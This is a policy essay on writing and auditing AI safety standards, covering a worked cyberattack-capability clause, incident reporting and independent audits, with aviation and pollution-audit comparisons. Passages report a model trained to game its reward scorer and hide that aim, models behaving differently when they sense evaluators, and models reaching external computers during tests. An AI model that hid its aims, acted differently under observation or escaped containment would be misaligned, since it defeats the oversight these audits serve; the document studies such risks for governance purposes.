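### A worked clause on cyberattacks

An auditor could apply the version below. Its numbers are illustrative, but a real clause would need numbers in most of the same places.

| Part of the clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model takes control of a hardened network, told only the goal, in at least 1 attempt in 100 |
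| Test set | Ten secret networks built to current defensive guidance, with no planted way in |
| Effort | Safeguards off, with the tools and computing that a well-funded criminal group could afford |
| Runs | 30 on each network, 300 in all |
| Confidence | The model passes only if the 95% upper limit on its success rate is below 1% |
| Review | A government institute reruns a sample and reads the records; the developer doesn't choose the reviewers |
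| Consequence | The developer reports within 24 hours, isolates the model and doesn't release it until the reviewers accept its safeguards |

The 1% limit could come from a method that Koessler and colleagues recommend, in which a regulator or company first decides how much risk to accept and then works back to a capability. Suppose a government would accept one extra serious attack on infrastructure every ten years, or 0.1 a year. If 200 groups a year tried to use the model for such an attack and 1 in 20 got past its safeguards, there would be 10 attempts a year. To keep the expected number of attacks at 0.1 a year, no more than 1 in 100 of those attempts could succeed. If 2,000 groups tried, the limit would have to be 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, so Koessler and colleagues sensibly want such calculations to inform a capability threshold rather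 than determine it.

For the test set, writers could copy much of Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with the models. Testing without safeguards is right for this clause because attackers may find a way past them, and a separate clause can test how hard that is.

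Testers' effort matters because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. To draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation, testers write better instructions, give the model hacking tools and let it work for longer. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks companies to match the elicitation that likely misusers could manage. It doesn't quantify this, but its requirements for protecting models against theft describe an attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That description would work just as well for elicitation. The code also suggests that testers should usually have at least 20 business days. Criminals with several months would probably get more out of the model, so the limit needs a safety margin.

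OpenAI has its own leaders do the review. Its *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend what safeguards a model needs. These people know the model better than outsiders do, but they work for a company that wants to sell it.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows why the clause should also specify the consequences. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. "Cannot rule out" is a good rule for a standard to adopt because it makes uncertainty count against release. In November, however, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating. Its framework allows this if OpenAI itself judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

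### How little a few clean runs prove

Twelve runs were enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, but twelve failures would not have been enough to show that it couldn't.

The calculation works as it did for failure-free flight hours, with runs in place of hours. If a model succeeds in a fraction q of its attempts, the chance that it fails all n runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence:

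(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 12 runs, q is about 0.22, so a model that failed all 12 might still succeed in 22% of attempts. At that rate, a criminal who tried ten times would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once. By the same formula, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78%.

The costs below use $168 a run, the median that Constantin gives for GPT-6.2 Astra.

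| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | $2,000 |
| 29 | 10% | $4,900 |
| 59 | 5% | $9,900 |
| 299 | 1% | $50,000 |

A developer of advanced AI can easily afford the runs in the last row. One success in 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, so the model would fail under the example clause. A developer who thinks the success was a fluke can pay for more runs.

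Paying for more runs doesn't make the tests more varied. If all these runs take place on one network, 300 failures are little evidence of how the model would do against a different company's defences. To estimate the share of hardened networks that a model can enter, ten networks provide a sample of ten, and a model that fails on all of them could still plausibly enter as many as 26% of such networks. Each network takes five months to build, so networks are the scarce resource. The ten members of the institutes' international network could each build one and share them, though each would have to trust the other nine to keep its network secret.

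### Other ways to write the requirement

ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, requires no such measurement. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, choose controls or justify leaving them out, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. But the company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so it could record that its model helps hackers, have its managers accept that risk and keep its certificate.

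A company can therefore hold a valid certificate and still have serious problems. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and in 2026 it disclosed that its models had reached external computers during tests. The certifier may have made no mistake, because the standard doesn't specify how to contain a model during testing. Certification is still worth having, because an auditor can't check a testing requirement at a company that keeps poor records.

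Fixed capability thresholds target dangerous abilities directly, but they become outdated quickly. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which hackers search a system for hidden text. OpenAI's best score rose from 27% in August to 76% in November, so it would have gone from well below a 50% threshold to well above it in three months. Thresholds also cover only the abilities that somebody thought to list, and they give a developer close to the threshold a reason to test less thoroughly.

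A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, supported by evidence the developer chooses. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In the paper's sketch of a safety case, the objective is for the system to have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer argues that the model can't cause such harm even if someone tries to make it do so, and supports this with capability tests and expert opinion. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in tools and instructions, after which the developer has to write a new case.

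GPT-6.2 Astra can do damage through cyberattacks, so OpenAI could no longer argue that the model is incapable of it and would have to argue that its safeguards hold. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems.

Safety cases became common after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics blamed fixed design rules for discouraging companies from thinking about their own hazards. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they are, and some critics think they create false confidence. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, the year after its safety case was completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case's writers had left many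 hazards open or unclassified, and that everyone involved assumed an aircraft with such a long record must be safe anyway. An AI company that had already announced a launch date would be under similar pressure to find its model safe.

The three approaches work better together because their weaknesses differ. A management system can ensure that records are kept, thresholds can determine when a model needs special treatment, and a safety case can set out why a model above the threshold is acceptable. The safety case should come last, because it takes the most skill to review and only a few models at a time would need one.

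### What the EU's code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's code already combines the approaches in roughly this way. The European Commission notes that it applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Signing is optional, and Meta refused to sign. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026.

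Each signatory writes a safety framework that covers at least biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. For each danger, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying the decision.

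The code is specific about procedure. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A call for applicants that stays open for 20 business days would count as such a search. The company can't delay publishing most outside findings by more than 30 business days.

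The code is much vaguer about danger. It doesn't state how many networks a model may break into, how large the safety margin should be or what makes a risk acceptable. The company being judged sets these limits itself, so two careful companies could give the same model different ratings and both comply. The drafters had a reason to leave out numbers, since any they chose in July 2025 would probably be out of date by now.

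This is partly offset by a rule that each danger must have at least one tier the model has not reached. A company whose model reaches the top of its scale therefore has to extend the scale. If OpenAI relied on "Critical" as its top tier, it would need a higher one for GPT-6.2 Astra.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter might shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard. It has at least shaped company documents, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the danger of cyberattacks in nearly the same words as the code.

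### Ten doublings in one drafting cycle

Even a well-written clause won't stay useful for long. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. An ISO standard can take 36 months to write, enough for ten doublings, or 1,024-fold growth. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon, about the longest METR has measured for a public model, would grow to roughly 14 years of full-time work.

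That last figure is only a rough guide, because trends in technology often change. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real work inside AI companies is much messier than METR's tasks. It found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons derived from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and that OpenAI's figure grew more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. This is a serious objection to the forecasts, but at METR's pace a gap of 33 times would give slow committees only about 18 more months, the time it takes for five doublings. The last column of the table shows the results if the pace is half what METR found.

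| Time between revisions | Growth at METR's pace | Growth at half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months (ISO's fastest path) | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 years (typical for ICAO) | 102 times | 10 times |
| 3 years | 1,024 times | 32 times |

Even monthly revisions won't make a standard accurate if it depends on tests in which models can already do nearly all the tasks. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few long tasks left to separate strong models from very strong ones. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the pace METR now reports.

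### Review dates, annexes and emergency changes

The EU code has much shorter review intervals than the five years typical of ISO standards. A company reviews its framework at least every 12 months and normally updates the report on its most capable models every six. But reviewers can meet on time and change nothing. An expiry date puts more pressure on them, because if a test set lapsed after six months, companies couldn't keep claiming to have passed it, and the people responsible for it would have to renew or replace it.

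Some changes shouldn't wait for a scheduled date. The code also requires a new report when a model gains tools or abilities that undermine the old one. A standard could set a similar trigger for the tests themselves by retiring any network that a model enters in more than half its runs, a rule that would have retired Zero Energy after its first use.

Someone must be able to replace a test without reopening the whole standard, and delegated annexes make this possible. The main text states the duty, and a smaller expert body controls an annex with the details. The AI Act has a similar provision. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can change that figure itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months.

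The drawback is that the annex may contain nearly everything that matters. If the expert body raised the permitted success rate from 1% to 10%, it would substantially change the standard without editing the main text. The experts should therefore be free to replace tests and require more runs, but governments should have to vote on any change that would allow a model the old rule would have blocked.

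Aviation also allows emergency changes to its requirements. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond to the faulty software. The order did not require the software to be fixed, and in March 2019 a second aircraft crashed. An emergency change made before anyone understands the cause may be wrong, so it should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the full body confirms it. Emergency changes should also be allowed to stop an AI model's use altogether, since grounding the 737 MAX after the first crash would have saved the 157 people who died in the second.

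### How aviation learns from accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention governs accident investigation. Its central rule is that investigators work only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Prosecutors and courts can still hold proceedings, but separately from the investigation.

The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. Indonesia led in 2018, and the United States took part because an American company had designed and built the aircraft. Investigators issue a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish the final one within a year. They send safety recommendations to whoever can act on them, and a government that receives one has 90 days to explain what it will do. If a recommendation exposes a gap in the international rules, ICAO can amend them. People talk more freely to investigators who aren't building a case against them, and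 for similar reasons the annex restricts the release of cockpit recordings.

Accidents are rare, so aviation also collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

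The FAA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because pilots were unlikely to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports. NASA's analysts may phone them with questions, and then the analysts remove the names and publish the lessons. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. If it learns of an unintentional violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports.

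### Reporting duties for AI

Developers of advanced AI have had to report serious incidents in the EU since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and METR lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that apply to these developers.

| Source of the duty | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
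| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the code, the reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then updates an unresolved case every four weeks and sends a final report, with the root cause, within 60 days of resolving it.

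Suppose that during a test a model breaks into a hospital's computers, changes nothing and hurts nobody. The EU code would probably give the developer five days to report this. In California the developer might not have to report it, because most of the law's definition of a reportable incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so the duty to report would depend on how the model got out.

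A shared severity scale would let governments compare such cases. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including severity. Others want a scale closer to the nuclear industry's, which has seven levels, each about ten times worse than the one below. Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and took a month to raise it to 7. The bigger difficulty for AI is that the hospital break-in would score close to zero for harm, although it might be the year's most important warning. A useful scale would have one score for the harm done and another for the worst that could plausibly have followed.

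The reports also have to reach the people who revise the standard. Each final report should state which clause ought to have prevented the incident. If no such clause existed, the standard needs one. If the model had passed the relevant test, the test or the elicitation was too weak and the annex should change. If the company ignored a sound clause, revision won't help and the regulator has to act.

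Under the EU code, a company may have to reassess its model after an incident, even one involving another company's similar model. But developers send their reports to the AI Office, and the code doesn't require the Office to share the lessons with other developers. Like TWA, a developer could be unaware of a warning that another organization already had.

### Why companies and their staff hold back

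A company that reports an incident gives evidence to regulators and to anyone who might sue, and it may reveal its methods to competitors. It can also look more dangerous than a rival that had the same incident and kept quiet. If a breach carries a penalty of 100 and the chance of discovery is 1 in 10, a company that stays silent faces an expected penalty of 10, compared with 100 if it reports the breach.

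To make reporting worthwhile, the penalty after an honest report has to fall below 10, or the penalty for concealment has to be much higher. If hiding the breach raised the penalty to 500, the expected penalty for silence would be 50, and a company would gain by reporting as long as the penalty and bad publicity together came to less than 50. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps but isn't immunity. Full immunity would go too far, since a company could then release a reckless model and confess afterwards. Aviation's compromise seems about right for near misses. It protects people who promptly report unintentional mistakes, but it doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

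Employees often know about a danger first, and they have more to lose by reporting it. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after journalists exposed it. In California, large developers must now provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and may not retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger. But the law covers only staff whose job includes managing such risks, so an engineer on another team who reported one might not be protected.

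Samwald and colleagues are surprisingly weak on protecting whistleblowers. They mention not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities only as an example of what a healthy company might do. The EU's whistleblower directive fills much of the gap because it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but a worker who reports a danger that breaks no rule has less protection. An international standard should require protection from retaliation and extend it to contractors, who do much of the testing.

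Anonymity will be harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. NASA can make a report anonymous by removing the name and flight number, because thousands of crews might have made the same mistake. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so rivals may guess which one was involved from a description of what went wrong. An AI reporting body could combine several incidents before publishing, or wait a few months, although a delay of 3.6 months would publish the lesson one doubling late. For urgent dangers, it would do better to warn the other developers privately at once and leave out the company's name, even if they can guess it.

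## Auditing AI companies

Incident reports depend on a company noticing and admitting its own problems. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company meets a standard. Suppose a developer has tested its model under the cyberattack clause above, recorded no break-ins in 300 runs and now wants to release the model. An auditor has to decide whether to believe those records.

### Agreeing on the scope

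The company and the auditor first agree on the scope, meaning which models, clauses and months the audit covers. A narrow scope can make an honest report misleading. If the audit covers only the model on sale, the auditor won't see a stronger one that the company's researchers use every day. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. The standard should therefore set a minimum scope.

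An audit's criteria matter as much as its scope. Transformer's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* describes a law Illinois passed in July 2026, under which auditors check whether AI companies keep their own promises. A developer that promises little will pass easily. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. That is much harder to judge, and auditors will reach different conclusions unless a standard defines "good enough".

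### What the auditor can see

| Access | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Outside use, with a customer's account | Whether the product on sale gives harmful help | What the model could do without safeguards; anything about unreleased models |
| Test access with safeguards off | What the model can do | Whether the developer's own records are honest |
| Internal documents | What the developer tested, found and decided | Anything that nobody wrote down or handed over |
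| Weights and training data | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities; traces of aims the model doesn't reveal | How the developer makes its decisions |
| Staff | Which documents matter, who objected and why | Problems the staff don't know about or are afraid to mention |

An auditor can open a customer account without the company's help and use it to check everything the company provides, but customer access is weak on its own. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers and to hide this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim had three days to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. An experiment with four teams and one planted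 aim can't show how much the weights and the training data each helped, but it suggests that questioning a model is a poor way to find out what its training has taught it.

Developers have good reason to guard their weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. An auditor can get most of the benefit of access to the weights by running its own tools on the developer's computers, without permission to remove any data.

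Auditors can be given too many documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in *AI leaders want to slow frontier AI* (Krywko, 2026) that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. An engineer can tell an auditor in five minutes that the company cut a test short, but working that out from the files might take weeks.

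Anthropic now gives some evaluators what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that these evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. It also says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Six people from METR received this kind of access in October.

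An auditor with deep access can disagree with a company on substance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody could have judged that with only a customer's account. METR had a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and a good deal of other unpublished data.

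However, auditors who work beside a company's employees may come to like them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In accounting, American law partly addresses this problem by making the partner who leads a listed company's audit step down after five years. AI auditors could rotate sooner, although each replacement would need months to learn how the company works.

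### Testing the tests

For the cyberattack clause, the auditor first has to confirm that the developer tested the model it intends to sell. To do this, the auditor compares the hash of the tested model with the hash of the model going on sale. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if even one weight changes. The auditor also checks that customers won't get tools that the testers never tried.

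The auditor next checks the records of the 300 runs. If 5% of them are faulty, an auditor who picks 59 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record. This works only if the auditor chooses the records and the list of runs is complete. A developer could otherwise run the test 400 times and leave out the 100 runs that went badly, so the auditor should compare the list with the computing bills. The auditor then reruns part of the test with its own instructions and tools, in case the developer didn't try very hard.

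A model may behave differently with an auditor than with a customer. Krywko reported that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave leading models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI laboratories. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

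Chiodo proposes sampling the model when nothing signals that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, since anonymous accounts and samples of real use can confirm test results, but an auditor still has to build artificial tests for dangers that have not yet appeared.

### The report and the black ink

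A useful audit report covers each clause of the standard, gives the evidence for each finding, and lists what the auditor could not examine. Companies will want to remove parts of the report, and they should remove findings that would help attackers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the company would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but couldn't remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact at the start has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

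The first big test came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

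Disclosing cuts is much better than making them silently, because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. They still can't check METR's reasoning. A standard could require two versions of each report, a public one and a full one for a government institute with a duty of secrecy. The institute, rather than the company, would then decide whether a disputed passage was too dangerous to publish.

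### Correction and follow-up

If the developer fails a clause, the auditor should set a deadline for fixing the problem based on the danger. Thirty days might be enough for a missing record. A model that broke into a hardened network in 6 runs out of 300 should stay unreleased until the developer has fixed its safeguards and the auditor has tried to defeat them. The auditor shouldn't design the repair, because it would later be judging its own work.

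Audit frequency matters more for AI than for most products. At the pace METR measured, AI abilities grow about tenfold between annual audits. A Massachusetts bill combines annual compliance checks with independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months, which is much closer to the right pace for testing.

### What happened in Gujarat

All of this depends on the auditor wanting to find the truth. In most industries, the company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to overlook problems.

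Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, used this arrangement to monitor pollution. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor every year to measure what came out of their chimneys and drains and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years.

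About half of the plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random. Each assigned auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, which was high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers then repeated a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, many auditors made up their numbers. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

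The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants differ). The drop was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state.

The experiment is unusually strong evidence because its comparison group faced the same regulator in the same years. Its main limitation is that the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much random assignment would have achieved without the central fee or the repeat measurements.

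### Six clients and a handful of auditors

Central payment would transfer to AI most easily. Developers could pay a levy into a fund each year, and the fund would hire the auditors. When Anthropic announced that it was paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

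Suppose an auditor has a contract worth $10 million a year with the company it audits, and expects a damning report to bring a 50% chance of losing it. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $5 million on average. If someone re-checks one report in five and catches a softened finding half the time, the auditor has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $50 million to make softening a finding less profitable than honesty. If the fund assigns and pays the auditor instead, a damning report costs the auditor nothing, and a much smaller penalty is enough to deter softened findings.

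Random assignment of auditors transfers less well to AI. Six companies signed the White House Accord, the main American commitment to outside audits. If only three auditors were competent to examine them, each would audit the same developer about every third year and would still have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Random assignment would at least stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

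Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could put a probe into the same chimney. A second auditor could similarly re-check the cyberattack clause by rerunning the test on a frozen copy of the model. Re-checking a judgement that the developer's safeguards are adequate would be harder, since two honest experts might disagree. The workload is still manageable. Auditing six companies every four months would make 18 audits a year, and re-checking a fifth would mean about four. Government institutes such as CAISI already have staff who could do this.

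Two differences from Gujarat are more worrying. First, the Gujarati auditors knew how to measure smoke and chose not to, whereas an AI auditor may try hard and still miss a dangerous ability. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported questions about the state of the science as well as about evaluators' independence. Better incentives can make auditors honest, but they can't give auditors knowledge they lack. Second, the Gujarati plants cleaned up because a regulator that could shut them down was reading the reports, and most AI auditors' reports don't go to a regulator with that power.

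### Friends, customers and accreditors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's own evaluators show how hard it is to find both expertise and independence.

METR has the expertise to audit AI companies, and it told Axios that it takes no money from the leading laboratories (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). Its personal connections to the industry are a weakness. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could end its access at any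 time. The last point is the most serious, because Anthropic would have this power even if METR's staff had no ties to its employees. AI companies reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have built AI models are well suited to judging them.

Accenture is less dependent on this circle but has a commercial conflict. It makes money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to large customers. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so the firm could survive losing the work, but its evaluation team might not.

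A government that refused both kinds of auditor might have none left. "The AI universe is a very small one," Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Transformer. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, since nobody else can check that role's work. Representative Sara Jacobs is drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing while the supply of independent auditors grows. This seems sensible, because a law that required more auditors than exist would mostly produce bad ones.

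Someone also has to accredit the auditors. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would like to do this, but the companies would then have a say in who may inspect them. A public body would be a better choice, as long as it also checked the auditors' finished work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this for financial audits after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor had approved misleading accounts. The board now inspects the largest audit firms every year. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than that, but the firms that fell short were qualified and knew their work might be inspected.

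### When Boeing checked Boeing

A regulator short of experts can let the company's own experts do the checking, and aviation regulators have done so for decades. US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees were authorized to check designs on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX early in the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

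The most important thing the FAA missed was a change to the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The original design let the software tilt the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The software relied on one sensor, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

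Boeing had classed such a failure in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. According to investigators for a House of Representatives committee, Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this. The FAA officials who agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual didn't know how powerful it had become. In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, and 39% of those who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

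The second crash, in Ethiopia, happened on 10 March 2019. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA meanwhile announced that the aircraft was still airworthy. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the United States did so a few hours later.

The FAA said it was waiting for evidence linking the two crashes, a defensible rule for an expert regulator. But it had also approved the aircraft's design, so grounding it meant admitting a possible mistake. Regulators in Beijing and Singapore knew less about the aircraft and had less to lose by acting on suspicion. An international AI standard should likewise let any participating government suspend a model without waiting for the country that approved it to act.

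Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual company employees who do checks on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them risk fines. The FAA also may not delegate the review of a critical system until it has validated the assumptions about how people will respond. It had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final certificate for each new 737 MAX and begun issuing them all itself. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks.

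There is still a good case for delegation. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An official review in 2020 judged the system effective and recommended improving it rather than ending it. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft better than any civil servant could. The gap is wider in AI, where a government institute may see a model for a few weeks while its developers have worked on it for months.

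But Boeing had the expertise. People inside the company knew about the slow reaction in the simulator and the stronger software, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. So an AI developer can reasonably carry out the 300 runs itself, but the regulator or auditor should still examine the assumptions behind them, such as how much effort an attacker would make. The developer should have to report every change that makes a model more capable, and its testers need a way to contact the regulator without asking their managers.

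### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

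It contains four commitments, which had no dates until the companies met administration officials on 3 December. The dates below come from *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (Reuters, 2026) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Commitment | Deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
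| An internal team that checks the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its protection from managers |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Qualifications, access and a completion date |
| An independent board committee that receives the findings and sees that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone outside sees the findings |

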